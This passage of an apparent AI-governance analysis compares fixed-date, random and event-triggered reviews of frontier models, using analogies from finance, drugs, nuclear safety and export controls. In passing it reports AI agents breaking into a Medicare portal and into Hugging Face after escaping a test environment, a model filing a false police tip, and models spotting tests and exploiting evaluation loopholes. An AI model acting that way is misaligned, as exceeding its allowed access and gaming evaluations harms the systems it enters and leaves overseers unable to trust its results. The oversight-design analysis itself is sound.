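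Regulators sometimes want developers to stay below a threshold, just as speed limits are meant to make drivers slow down. Staying just below is a problem when the threshold measures danger only indirectly, as training compute does. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but this doesn't show that the company was avoiding the threshold, because cheaper training also has commercial benefits. An unusual cluster of training runs just below the threshold would be better evidence of avoidance.

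A developer could also split one large improvement into several updates, none of which counts as "substantial" under California law. The remedy suggested earlier is to compare each version with the last fully reviewed one. This is easy for test scores but harder for new tools or wider access, which have no common scale.

If a review starts when a developer has grounds to believe that capability has changed, the developer has a reason to measure less, which can be hard to detect. Carrier Management (2020) reported that some American states resisted newer air monitors because they feared that higher readings would trigger limits on new industry. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou developed a test for a subtler tactic, in which local governments switch off monitors when they expect bad air. The test checks whether shutdowns coincide with the governments'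 own pollution alerts. An AI regulator could similarly check whether a developer skips evaluations when it expects a large improvement, such as at the end of a big training run.

A developer can also run too few tests to reveal a problem. Suppose it reports that its monitoring catches 40 per cent of attempted misuse, when the true rate is 35 per cent. Under the rule Burnat and Davidson use, with no extra tolerance, auditors flag a gap larger than ordinary sampling error. They allow about 3 points with 1,000 test cases, which exposes the exaggeration, but almost 10 points with 100 cases, which lets it pass. A minimum sample size would prevent this.

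### The case for the calendar

Despite these problems, fixed dates let an agency hire staff and book specialists a year ahead. The EPA chose its fixed cycle partly because random monitoring would have cost more to administer, as Zou explains. But only the reviewers need to know the dates. An agency could draw next year's schedule by lottery, budget for it and keep it secret from developers. This doesn't work for event-triggered reviews, because the agency can't predict when they will happen.

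Unpredictable triggers can overwhelm reviewers, because delays grow steeply as a team nears full capacity. If triggers occur at random, each review takes s weeks and the team is busy for a share u of the time, the standard queueing formula gives:

average delay before a review starts = su/(2(1 − u))

Suppose one team needs two weeks per review. With 12 triggers a year, the team is busy 46 per cent of the time and the average delay is about six days. With 24, it is busy 92 per cent of the time and the average delay is 12 weeks. Evenly spaced reviews would cause no queue at either rate.

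A breakthrough that affects every developer at once is worse still. Even then, as calculated earlier, one team reviewing twelve models would on average start each review sooner than under a yearly calendar. Reviewers could also take the most dangerous models first. A calendar avoids a queue only because the models wait for their scheduled dates instead. The main risk is that an overloaded team rushes its reviews, so an agency that relies on triggers needs spare staff.

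Fixed dates also make results easier to compare over time. Reviewers who test only after signs of trouble get a skewed picture of how often things go wrong. Regular testing avoids that bias, but developers who prepare for the date introduce another, as the air pollution readings show. To compare results over time, reviewers only need to repeat the same short test, which takes much less work than a full review.

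Some safeguards weaken without a noticeable event, for instance when experienced staff leave or people stop reading alerts. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) offers some support for regular checks. In one case of its model, the inspector keeps monitoring even after a long period without violations, because conditions may have changed. Random visits can catch decline that nobody measures and that a trigger would therefore miss. This is an argument for holding some reviews without a trigger, whether or not the developer knows the date.

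The strongest argument for scheduled review is that it does not depend on anyone admitting that an event occurred. Many triggers rely on a developer to report bad news about its own product, and a manager who does so may delay a launch or invite a lawsuit. Aviation shows the danger of relying on companies' own assurances. Achim and Knoepfle recount that by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX then killed 346 people, and congressional investigators largely blamed insufficient oversight by the regulator.

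Lower fines for early disclosure would encourage developers to report capability gains. But in Achim and Knoepfle's model, lower fines work only because the regulator keeps inspecting companies that report no problem. If reviews happen only when triggered, a developer that hides a gain in an internal model may face no review of it until public release, which customers can see whether or not the developer reports it.

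## Combining fixed dates with triggers

A combined rule requires a review when a trigger occurs or when a fixed date arrives, whichever comes first. The trigger shortens the usual wait because reviewers can start soon after somebody notices a change. The fixed date limits the damage when a developer overlooks or hides a change. American securities and drug regulators have used combined rules for decades, and several proposals for AI auditing include them.

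### How the two parts fit together

Besides shortening the wait, a good trigger lets a regulator hold scheduled reviews less often. Suppose that safeguards already allow for steady growth, and that the trigger catches a share q of capability jumps. The calendar then has to deal only with the rest. In the earlier formula for the best review interval, the number of jumps a month, v, becomes (1 − q)v:

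T* = √(2K/(a(1 − q)vJ))

A trigger that catches three quarters of jumps doubles the best interval between scheduled reviews. Nobody knows what share of jumps a trigger would catch for AI, since a jump that everyone missed leaves no record. A regulator that believes the share is 75 per cent when it is really 25 per cent will set an interval about 1.7 times as long as it should be.

A scheduled review is also a poor backstop if it relies on the same evidence as the trigger. Suppose the trigger misses 30 per cent of jumps in capability and the scheduled review misses 20 per cent. If the misses are independent, both miss 6 per cent of jumps. If both rely on the same flawed test, they can both miss as many as 20 per cent. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before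 release. Scheduled reviewers should therefore also look at other evidence, such as staff interviews and records of how people use the model.

A combined rule must also specify whether an early review restarts the clock. The European Code's "whichever is sooner" clause leaves this open. Suppose an incident in month 11 leads to a review of safeguards against hacking. If that review restarts a yearly clock, the safeguards against biological weapons could go 23 months without a review. It would be safer to restart the clock only for what the reviewers examined.

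### Company accounts

American listed companies must file three quarterly reports a year, and the annual report covers the fourth quarter, as Hunton's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains. When something important happens in between, they must file a Form 8-K. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *How to Read an 8-K* gives a deadline of four business days for most events, including a bankruptcy, the loss of a major contract and the departure of a chief executive.

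Large companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their quarterly report, so news from the first day of the quarter could take about 130 days to appear there. It usually appears on Form 8-K within a week.

In 2004 the SEC added eight events to the list that companies must report on Form 8-K and replaced deadlines of five business days and 15 calendar days with a four-day deadline, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K*. It also moved some other items to the form, such as unregistered share sales. According to FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*, companies had previously reported these only in their quarterly or annual reports.

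*The New Form 8-K Disclosures* (Lerman and Livnat, 2010) found that trading volumes and share prices moved unusually around the filings, which suggests that the filings gave investors news. The periodic reports did not become less informative, perhaps because investors used them to work out what the earlier events meant. In this case, event reports and scheduled reports seem to have complemented each other.

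Form 8-K mostly relies on a list of specific events, some with numerical thresholds. For example, a company must report a private share sale if it exceeds 1 per cent of that class of shares, or 5 per cent for a smaller company. Such a list is easier to enforce than a general duty to report "material" changes, but it misses slow decline. A retailer that loses 2 per cent of its customers every month may never have an event to report, while its quarterly accounts will show the fall in sales. Some companies also miss the 8-K deadline or file at the last minute, according to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *Business Beats Basics* (2024).

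In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The new form would contain the same types of information for a longer period (Schollmeyer, Weiner and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). Companies would still have 40 days to file, so the longest wait between an event and the scheduled report covering it would grow from about 130 days to about 220. The CFA Institute and two other professional bodies warned that half-yearly filing would widen information gaps (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). The proposal was still pending in late November, when four professors argued that it overstates the benefits and understates the harms (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*). Companies would still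 have to report major events on Form 8-K, so these critics evidently don't think event reports can make up for fewer scheduled ones.

### Drug reactions

A company that sells an approved drug in the United States has 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't list. The FDA's regulation on reports after approval requires the company to include other reactions in periodic reports, which are due every quarter for the first three years and every year after that. The FDA can order a company to return to quarterly reports.

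The schedule is therefore tightest when the drug is new and least is known about it. An AI rule could copy this by requiring quarterly reviews in a model's first year, less frequent reviews after that, and quarterly reviews again after a serious incident.

The 15 days start only when the company hears of the reaction, and often it never hears. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. The system can still work for a widely used drug, because if a thousand patients have the same unusual reaction and 6 per cent of the cases are reported, there are 60 reports. By the same reasoning, incident reports should work better for an AI model with millions of users than for one that only its developer's staff can use.

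Individual reports are least useful when the harm is already common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial with a placebo group confirmed the danger. A model that slightly increased online fraud would be similarly hard to identify from incident reports. Reviewers would need to regularly compare fraud with and without the model's help.

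### Nuclear plants

European nuclear operators reassess the safety of each plant at least every ten years. Most national regulators expected this by 2011, and an EU directive made it a legal minimum in 2014. A ten-year interval suits a technology that changes slowly, but new knowledge can arrive suddenly, as it did on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

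Two weeks later, European leaders asked for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the EU. The tests began on 1 June and examined how each plant would cope with earthquakes, floods and the loss of power or cooling. If regulators had relied on the ten-yearly reviews, the average wait would have been about five years.

The stress tests also revealed failures of the scheduled reviews. The European Commission reported in October 2012 that some plants still lacked protections that countries had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Several ten-yearly reviews could have taken place in that time. The Commission estimated that the necessary improvements across the EU would cost €10–25 billion.

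The stress tests did not cover emergency plans for the area around each plant. The Commission's report came 19 months after the accident, and many of the improvements took years longer, so the quick start shortened only the first part of the lag. The tests also began only after a disaster. The 2014 directive now requires a country that has a serious nuclear accident to invite an international peer review without undue delay. Because the accident happened in Japan, that clause would not have started the stress tests, which European leaders chose to hold. An AI rule could avoid relying on such a choice by counting an incident at one developer as a trigger for others with similar models, as the European Code already does.

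### How a yearly AI report fell behind

The International AI Safety Report surveys scientific evidence and is backed by 30 countries. It has no power over developers, but it had the same timing problem as a yearly review.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was finished on 5 December 2024 and published in January. Between those dates, OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, which did far better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio, the report's chair, added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. The note was quick and honest, but Bengio could not redo the report's risk assessment in it, partly because nobody had published evidence of what o3 could do outside tests.

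By October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had decided to update *International AI Safety Report 2025* without waiting for the next edition. In the foreword to their first "Key Update", they explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace".

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First full report, with the note on o3 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards |
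| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and their effect on risks |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Capabilities, risks and safeguards |

The first update reported that the length of software task leading AI could complete half the time had risen in a year from 18 minutes to over two hours. It also covered biological risks, hacking and signs that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards and found that skilled attackers could still get past a model's defences about half the time if they had ten attempts.

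The first update came about ten months after the o3 announcement, and the next full report about fourteen months after. An update in spring 2025 would have been more timely but less informative, since a fast review often has to rely on thin evidence. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) recall in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models were then a recent development with uncertain implications. They published a short warning first and a fuller assessment once the evidence existed. This approach would also work for a regulator.

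### Matching the timing to what changes

Brundage and colleagues propose timing that ranges from yearly reviews of governance to continuous monitoring of deployed systems. This makes sense because some audit findings go out of date much faster than others. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest.

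The paper recommends yearly audits as a baseline, with half-yearly or quarterly ones for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. For an unexpected problem, auditors could do a limited review in six to eight weeks. Auditors would also need to keep revising their plans. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were closely directing the cyberattacks that criminals carried out with its model. Three months later it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan from the start of 2025 could easily have sent auditors to less urgent areas.

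The obvious worry is cost. Brundage and colleagues make rough estimates for four levels of audit.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything the company conceals, since auditors largely trust its statements |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
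| 3 | Continuous, over years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

If a developer released a major model every 110 days and paid for a level 1 audit each time, it would spend between $1 million and $2 million a year on audits. That is at most 0.4 per cent of $500 million in revenue, the threshold at which the American state laws impose their heaviest duties. For large developers, safety staff's time is probably a tighter limit than money, and the internal audit paper warns of "assurance fatigue" if audits are too frequent.

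A level 1 audit also depends heavily on what the developer tells the auditors. At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. A sensible rule might therefore combine level 1 audits at each release with a level 2 audit on a fixed date, when auditors have time to check whether the company's earlier statements were true.

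Limited access during a review at release can reduce the product delays that developers may object to. In summer 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. These partners could use the model during the review, and the public launch followed on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

### Certificates that lapse

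Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse. If a condition stated in a certificate, such as the model version, changed materially, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower level until somebody reviewed the change.

Under Form 8-K, a company that concludes investors should no longer rely on its past accounts must generally say so within four business days, even though the corrected accounts may come much later. Withdrawing an old conclusion takes much less time than reaching a new one. Similarly, if an AI certificate lapsed on the day a developer connected its model to powerful new tools, customers and insurers would know at once not to rely on the certificate, even if the new review took two months.

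Triggered reviews could suspend a certificate too often. Suppose a developer makes eight material changes a year and each review takes three weeks. If the reviews don't overlap, the certificate is suspended for 24 weeks of the year, and customers may start to ignore the suspensions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about planned changes in advance, so that much of the review can happen before the change takes effect. A certificate could also have separate parts, so that a change to the model's tools didn't suspend the findings on how the company guards its model weights. But both remedies need an agreed definition of a material change, which doesn't exist yet.

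A developer may also stay quiet about a change to keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest random checks of company logs, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and a rule that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason. They place certificates that lapse automatically in level 3, which they consider very difficult today but think might become possible in early 2027 if investment starts soon. Until then, certificates can expire after six or twelve months. An expiry date works even when nobody notices the change, so it is worth keeping after automatic lapsing becomes possible.

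### Permanent supervisors

Supervisors watch banks and nuclear plants all the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Big banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors can ask for almost any other document. The supervisors also examine the banks more deeply from time to time, so bank supervision is a combined system too.

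The closest proposal for AI is Amodei's for embedded evaluators. They could see internal models when the staff do, and investigate anything odd even if no rule listed it as a trigger. Placing teams the size of the Federal Reserve's at five frontier developers would take 75 to 100 people. That seems affordable, particularly if the companies paid through fees, as banks often do. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them already work for the developers.

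Access is a harder problem, because each supervisor who can see model weights or training methods might leak them. Supervisors could do the most sensitive work on the company's premises and machines. Most of the time they could use less sensitive material, such as test results, incident records and logs of how staff use the model.

Permanent supervisors may also come to see things as the company does, or hope to work there later. Economists call this regulatory capture, and daily contact makes it more likely. Regulators can rotate staff and restrict moves into the industry, though they then lose some knowledge of the company. A yearly review by people who have never worked with the company would be a further check, so a fixed date is useful even under constant supervision.

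Constant attention doesn't guarantee action either. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. It was not among the eight banks with the largest dedicated supervisory teams, but its supervisors had already found many of its problems. An AI supervisor would likewise need deadlines for developers to fix the problems it finds, and the power to stop a deployment when a developer misses them.

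### Thresholds with a buffer

An easier way to gain time is to design tests that give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. In its 2023 policy, alongside its fourfold testing trigger, Anthropic aimed for tests that would give warning a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Even if a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since its last test, it would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to reach the dangerous level. At tenfold growth a year, that would give the company about two months to finish testing and respond.

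A regulator can calculate the buffer from a forecast. Let m be the months between tests, L the months needed for the review and new safeguards, and d the expected doubling time:

buffer in doublings = (m + L)/d + allowance for error

Suppose AI would become dangerous in some field once it could handle 40-hour tasks. If tests run every three months, processing takes two months, and the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, the buffer needs to be 1.25 doublings. The trigger should therefore be set at about 17 hours, or lower to allow for error.

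Like the margin in safeguards described earlier, the buffer depends on the forecast. If capability starts to double every two months, a model just below 17 hours at one test could reach 48 hours by the next, with no warning to the developer. At that pace, the alarm would have to go off at seven hours. A one-off jump of more than 1.25 doublings could also leave the developer without warning.

Setting the alarm threshold lower means more reviews of models that aren't dangerous yet. These extra reviews are tolerable if the alarm leads to a review and preparations instead of a ban, because a developer whose models keep improving will need the stronger safeguards within months anyway. Someone also has to check the forecast on fixed dates, say every three months, and reset the threshold if progress has sped up. A buffer covers only abilities that somebody measures, so for unexpected ones a regulator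 would still need supervisors inside the company or a broad scheduled review.

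## How large the lag is under each rule

The full governance lag is hard to measure for frontier AI. US limits on computer exports have a longer record, with a date for each change, and several AI incidents in 2026 have dates for part of the lag. These dates help in choosing realistic inputs for an estimate.

### Export limits on computers

In the 1990s the American government required companies to get a licence to export powerful computers, which other countries could use to design weapons. The rule applied to computers above a set limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit had to rise as ordinary computers improved, so a late change left the rule too strict. AI reviews have the same timing problem, except that a late review leaves safeguards too weak.

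*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the history of the export limits. The limits varied by country from 1996, and the later rows of the table below show those for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

| Change | Limit in MTOPS | Months since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
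| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 24 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | About 24 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by what was then the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It therefore doubled about every ten months.

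The earlier formula for uneven intervals gives the average wait. If a new kind of computer was equally likely to appear at any time between January 1996 and January 2002, the average time until the next change was:

(42² + 7² + 6² + 5² + 12²) ÷ (2 × 72) = 2,018 ÷ 144 ≈ 14 months

Five evenly spaced changes would have cut this to 7.2 months. The 14 months run until the president announced a change, so they include both the wait for the government's review to begin and the review itself. Records rarely show when that review began, but they do for the last change. An industry group asked for it in August 2001, the president announced it in January 2002, and it took effect in March, so processing took six to seven months.

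Congress imposed the last two of those months as a waiting period. Under a defence act for 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above a certain power to the countries in this group. The president could raise that notification level, but the new level took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days, though it could last longer because the U.S. Code excludes days after Congress adjourns at the end of a session.

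The six-month wait delayed some of the 1999 changes. In August, a Federal Register notice immediately raised the limit for civilian buyers, but the limit for military buyers and the notification level stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until 1 February 2000, 190 days after the president's report to Congress. Adding six months to the 14-month average would make the lag about 20 months.

Ordinary machines kept improving in the meantime. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip could reach 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS by itself, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). That was up to twice the limit that had applied to military buyers in January. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the performance of the machines that had needed a licence ten years earlier.

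In August 2000 the industry expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so the president set the licence limit at 28,000 to leave a margin for growth. But the notification level didn't reach 28,000 until February 2001, when those machines were already due and the margin was nearly gone.

In 2002 the forecast erred in the other direction, predicting more powerful servers sooner than most companies made them. The president raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS on the grounds that ten companies would soon be selling servers of about that power. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making such a server by May. The Commerce Department replied that the administration had reviewed the matter thoroughly. AI reviewers who rely on developers' forecasts to set a margin could err in either direction.

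People could also link ordinary computers into a cluster, a problem that changing the limit faster would not have solved. A government advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit at the time. No single computer in such a cluster needed a licence. This was an early example of a systems gain. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine.

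Frequent reviews could also be incomplete. GAO found that the report justifying the August 2000 change covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of such computers.

The slowest step was acting on a finding. A Stanford University study concluded in late 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor measure, and GAO reported in December 2000 that experts considered it outdated and invalid. The United States replaced it in April 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of new formula for calculating computer performance* (2006). The 64 months between GAO's report and the replacement were all processing time, since the review was complete and its conclusion was public. Exporting countries agreed on a new measure only in December 2005, and the United States adopted it within four months.

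Even changing a number in the rules could take a year after countries had agreed on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) describes how the bureau added a December 2002 international revision to American rules on 10 December 2003.

### How long AI incidents went unreported

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

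| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office had been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while searching through billions of old agent runs. It then took 29 days to tell the agency, longer than any other step except finding the breach. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach.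 In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

In the other, less serious case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), so finding and reporting the tip took 81 days.

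These delays are only one part of governance lag. The OpenAI agent could probably have broken into the portal before 19 June, so the lag started before the breach. The lag continued after the agency received the email, because somebody still had to change the safeguards. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, at least six months after the breach. The Philadelphia case involved no capability jump, since models could fill in web forms long before July, but it shows how slowly a developer may notice what its own model has done.

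The delays matter under a rule where incidents trigger reviews. In both cases, people outside the company learned of the incident after about 2.7 months, so an outside reviewer could not have started earlier.

A publicly known incident can trigger a review much faster. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching records of its own hacking tests. Nine days later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reported three similar incidents.

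That fast search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic found the omitted set in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Three of the four incidents therefore came to light within days of the trigger, and the fourth about seven months after it happened.

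### The average lag under five rules

The following estimate compares five rules under the same assumptions:

- Processing takes two months, including the change to safeguards.
- A trigger that works starts a review half a month after the jump. A monthly test that never misses would have this average delay.
- Jumps are equally likely at any time.
- Scheduled and random reviews detect every jump, and a triggered review doesn't move the next scheduled date.

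For fixed dates the average wait is half the review interval, and for random dates it is the whole average interval, as calculated earlier.

| Rule | Calculation | Mean lag in months | Chance of a lag over six months | Longest lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review | 12/2 + 2 | 8 | 67% | 14 |
| Quarterly review | 3/2 + 2 | 3.5 | 0% | 5 |
| Random review, once a year on average | 12 + 2 | 14 | 72% | No limit |
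| Perfect trigger | 0.5 + 2 | 2.5 | 0% | 2.5 |
| Trigger that misses 30% of jumps, with annual review as a backstop | 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 8 | 4.2 | 20% | 14 |

The last mean is 4.15 before rounding. Without the backstop, jumps the trigger missed would never get a review, so the rule would have no finite average lag.

The 30 per cent figure is an assumption. Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents, but four is far too few for an estimate, and an incident is not the same as a capability jump.

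The combined rule has nearly as short an average lag as quarterly review, but a very different spread. Seven in ten jumps get new safeguards after two and a half months, while the rest take as long as under annual review. Under quarterly review, new safeguards never take more than five months. A regulator most concerned with the worst case would therefore prefer quarterly review, even if its average lag were slightly longer.

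By the same calculation, Anthropic's risk reports alone, published every three to six months, give an average lag of 3.5 to 5 months. Between risk reports, the company also publishes reports on incidents, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

### When a trigger beats quarterly review

Let m be the share of jumps that the trigger misses. The combined rule has the same average lag as quarterly review when:

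(1 − m) × 2.5 + m × 8 = 3.5

2.5 + 5.5m = 3.5, so m = 1/5.5 ≈ 18%

The trigger with an annual backstop therefore has the shorter average lag only if it misses fewer than about 18 per cent of jumps. To find out what this result depends on, let D be the trigger's delay, L the processing time, T the interval between backstop reviews and Q the interval of the schedule it competes with, all in months:

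(1 − m)(D + L) + m(T/2 + L) = Q/2 + L

m = (Q/2 − D) ÷ (T/2 − D)

The processing time L appears in every term and cancels out, so it doesn't affect the break-even miss rate. That rate depends heavily on the trigger's delay.

| Trigger's delay | Break-even miss rate against quarterly review |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Half a month | 18% |
| One month | 10% |
| One and a half months or more | The trigger never wins |

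Even if it missed nothing, a trigger that took 2.7 months to work, as long as the Australian and Philadelphia incidents took to reach outsiders, would have an average lag of 4.7 months. That is longer than the average lag under quarterly review.

When backstop reviews are more frequent, jumps that the trigger misses are reviewed sooner. With half-yearly backstop reviews and a half-month delay, the break-even miss rate is (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 40 per cent. The European Code's six-month updates for top models could therefore support a much less reliable trigger than a yearly review could, if developers don't use the exceptions.

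Quarterly review also requires more reviews. If there is one jump a year, a trigger that misses 30 per cent of jumps leads to 0.7 reviews a year on average, and the backstop adds one, for a total of 1.7 compared with four under the quarterly rule. Spacing 1.7 reviews a year evenly would put them about seven months apart and give an average lag of 5.5 months, compared with 4.2 under the combined rule. When both rules use the same number of reviews, the trigger has the shorter average lag unless it misses more than about 91 per cent of jumps.

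False alarms reduce this advantage. One false alarm a year would raise the total to 2.7 reviews, and the same number of evenly spaced reviews would also have an average lag of 4.2 months. The combined rule still has a shorter lag if reviewers carry out a full review after each false alarm, because they may find a jump that the trigger missed. If the false alarms come at random, these reviews lower the average lag to about 3.7 months. Running the trigger also costs money, particularly if it needs monthly tests.

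### How processing time and missed jumps change the result

The table gives the average lag in months for four processing times and several miss rates.

| Rule | Processing takes 1 month | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review, once a year on average | 13 | 14 | 18 | 24 |
| Annual review | 7 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Half-yearly review | 4 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Quarterly review | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
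| Trigger that misses 50%, annual backstop | 4.3 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Trigger that misses 30%, annual backstop | 3.2 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 14.2 |
| Trigger that misses 10%, annual backstop | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| Perfect trigger | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |

Replacing annual review with a perfect trigger shortens the lag by five and a half months, however long processing takes. That is more than three quarters of the lag if processing takes one month, but less than a third if it takes twelve. A perfect trigger with twelve months of processing leaves a longer lag than annual review with two months of processing.

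The shorter processing times fit a developer that can change its own safeguards. The six- and twelve-month columns are closer to the time a government takes to change a rule. The export limits had a six-month waiting period at one stage, and a revision that countries had already agreed on took a year to be added to American rules.

If each review occupies a team for six months, the regulator needs two teams to review quarterly. A single team could start a review only every six months, which would raise the average lag from 7.5 months to nine. The combined rule would keep a single team busy for about ten months of the year, so triggered reviews would often have to wait for the team to finish another review.

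### The lag in doublings

Capability keeps growing while reviewers respond to a jump. The length of task that AI can handle currently doubles about every 129 days, or 4.2 months. Dividing the average lag by this doubling time gives the number of doublings that ordinary growth adds before new safeguards take effect.

| Rule | Mean lag in months | Doublings during the lag | Growth during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
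| Annual review | 8 | 8 ÷ 4.2 = 1.9 | 3.7-fold |
| Trigger that misses 30%, annual backstop | 4.15 | 4.15 ÷ 4.2 = 1.0 | Twofold |

Suppose a jump takes AI from two-hour tasks to four-hour ones. After the average lag, AI can handle tasks of about 15 hours under annual review and about eight hours under the combined rule. New safeguards designed for the four-hour systems are therefore out of date when they take effect, unless reviewers have left a margin.

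With METR's faster estimate of 89 days, the figures rise to 2.7 doublings under annual review and 1.4 under the combined rule. Delay mattered less for the export limits, which rose slowly enough that a six-month wait equaled about 0.6 doublings, compared with 1.4 at the current pace of AI.

### What the estimate leaves out

Jumps that come with new models may not arrive at random times. If a developer always released just after a scheduled review, the average lag would rise to 14 months under annual review, five under quarterly review and about six under the combined rule. Where developers must assess a model before release, as under the European Code, the estimate applies best to models that a company uses only internally and to gains that appear after release.

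Developers would also learn to stay below the threshold, so a trigger that misses 10 per cent of jumps in its first year might miss more later.

The averages also treat every jump as equally harmful. A trigger is most likely to miss abilities that nobody thought to test, and safeguards may be weakest for those. If the jumps it misses are twice as harmful as the ones it catches, weighting the lags by harm lowers the break-even miss rate from 18 per cent to 10. The rate also falls to about 10 per cent if jumps with the same lag are equally harmful but harm grows with the square of the lag, because a jump that waits a year then counts for far more than several that each wait a month.

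Processing time affects the lag most. Raising it from one month to twelve adds 11 months under every rule, while replacing a trigger that never misses with one that always misses adds only five and a half months. Processing time does not affect the choice between the combined rule and quarterly review, which depends on how fast the trigger works and how often it misses.

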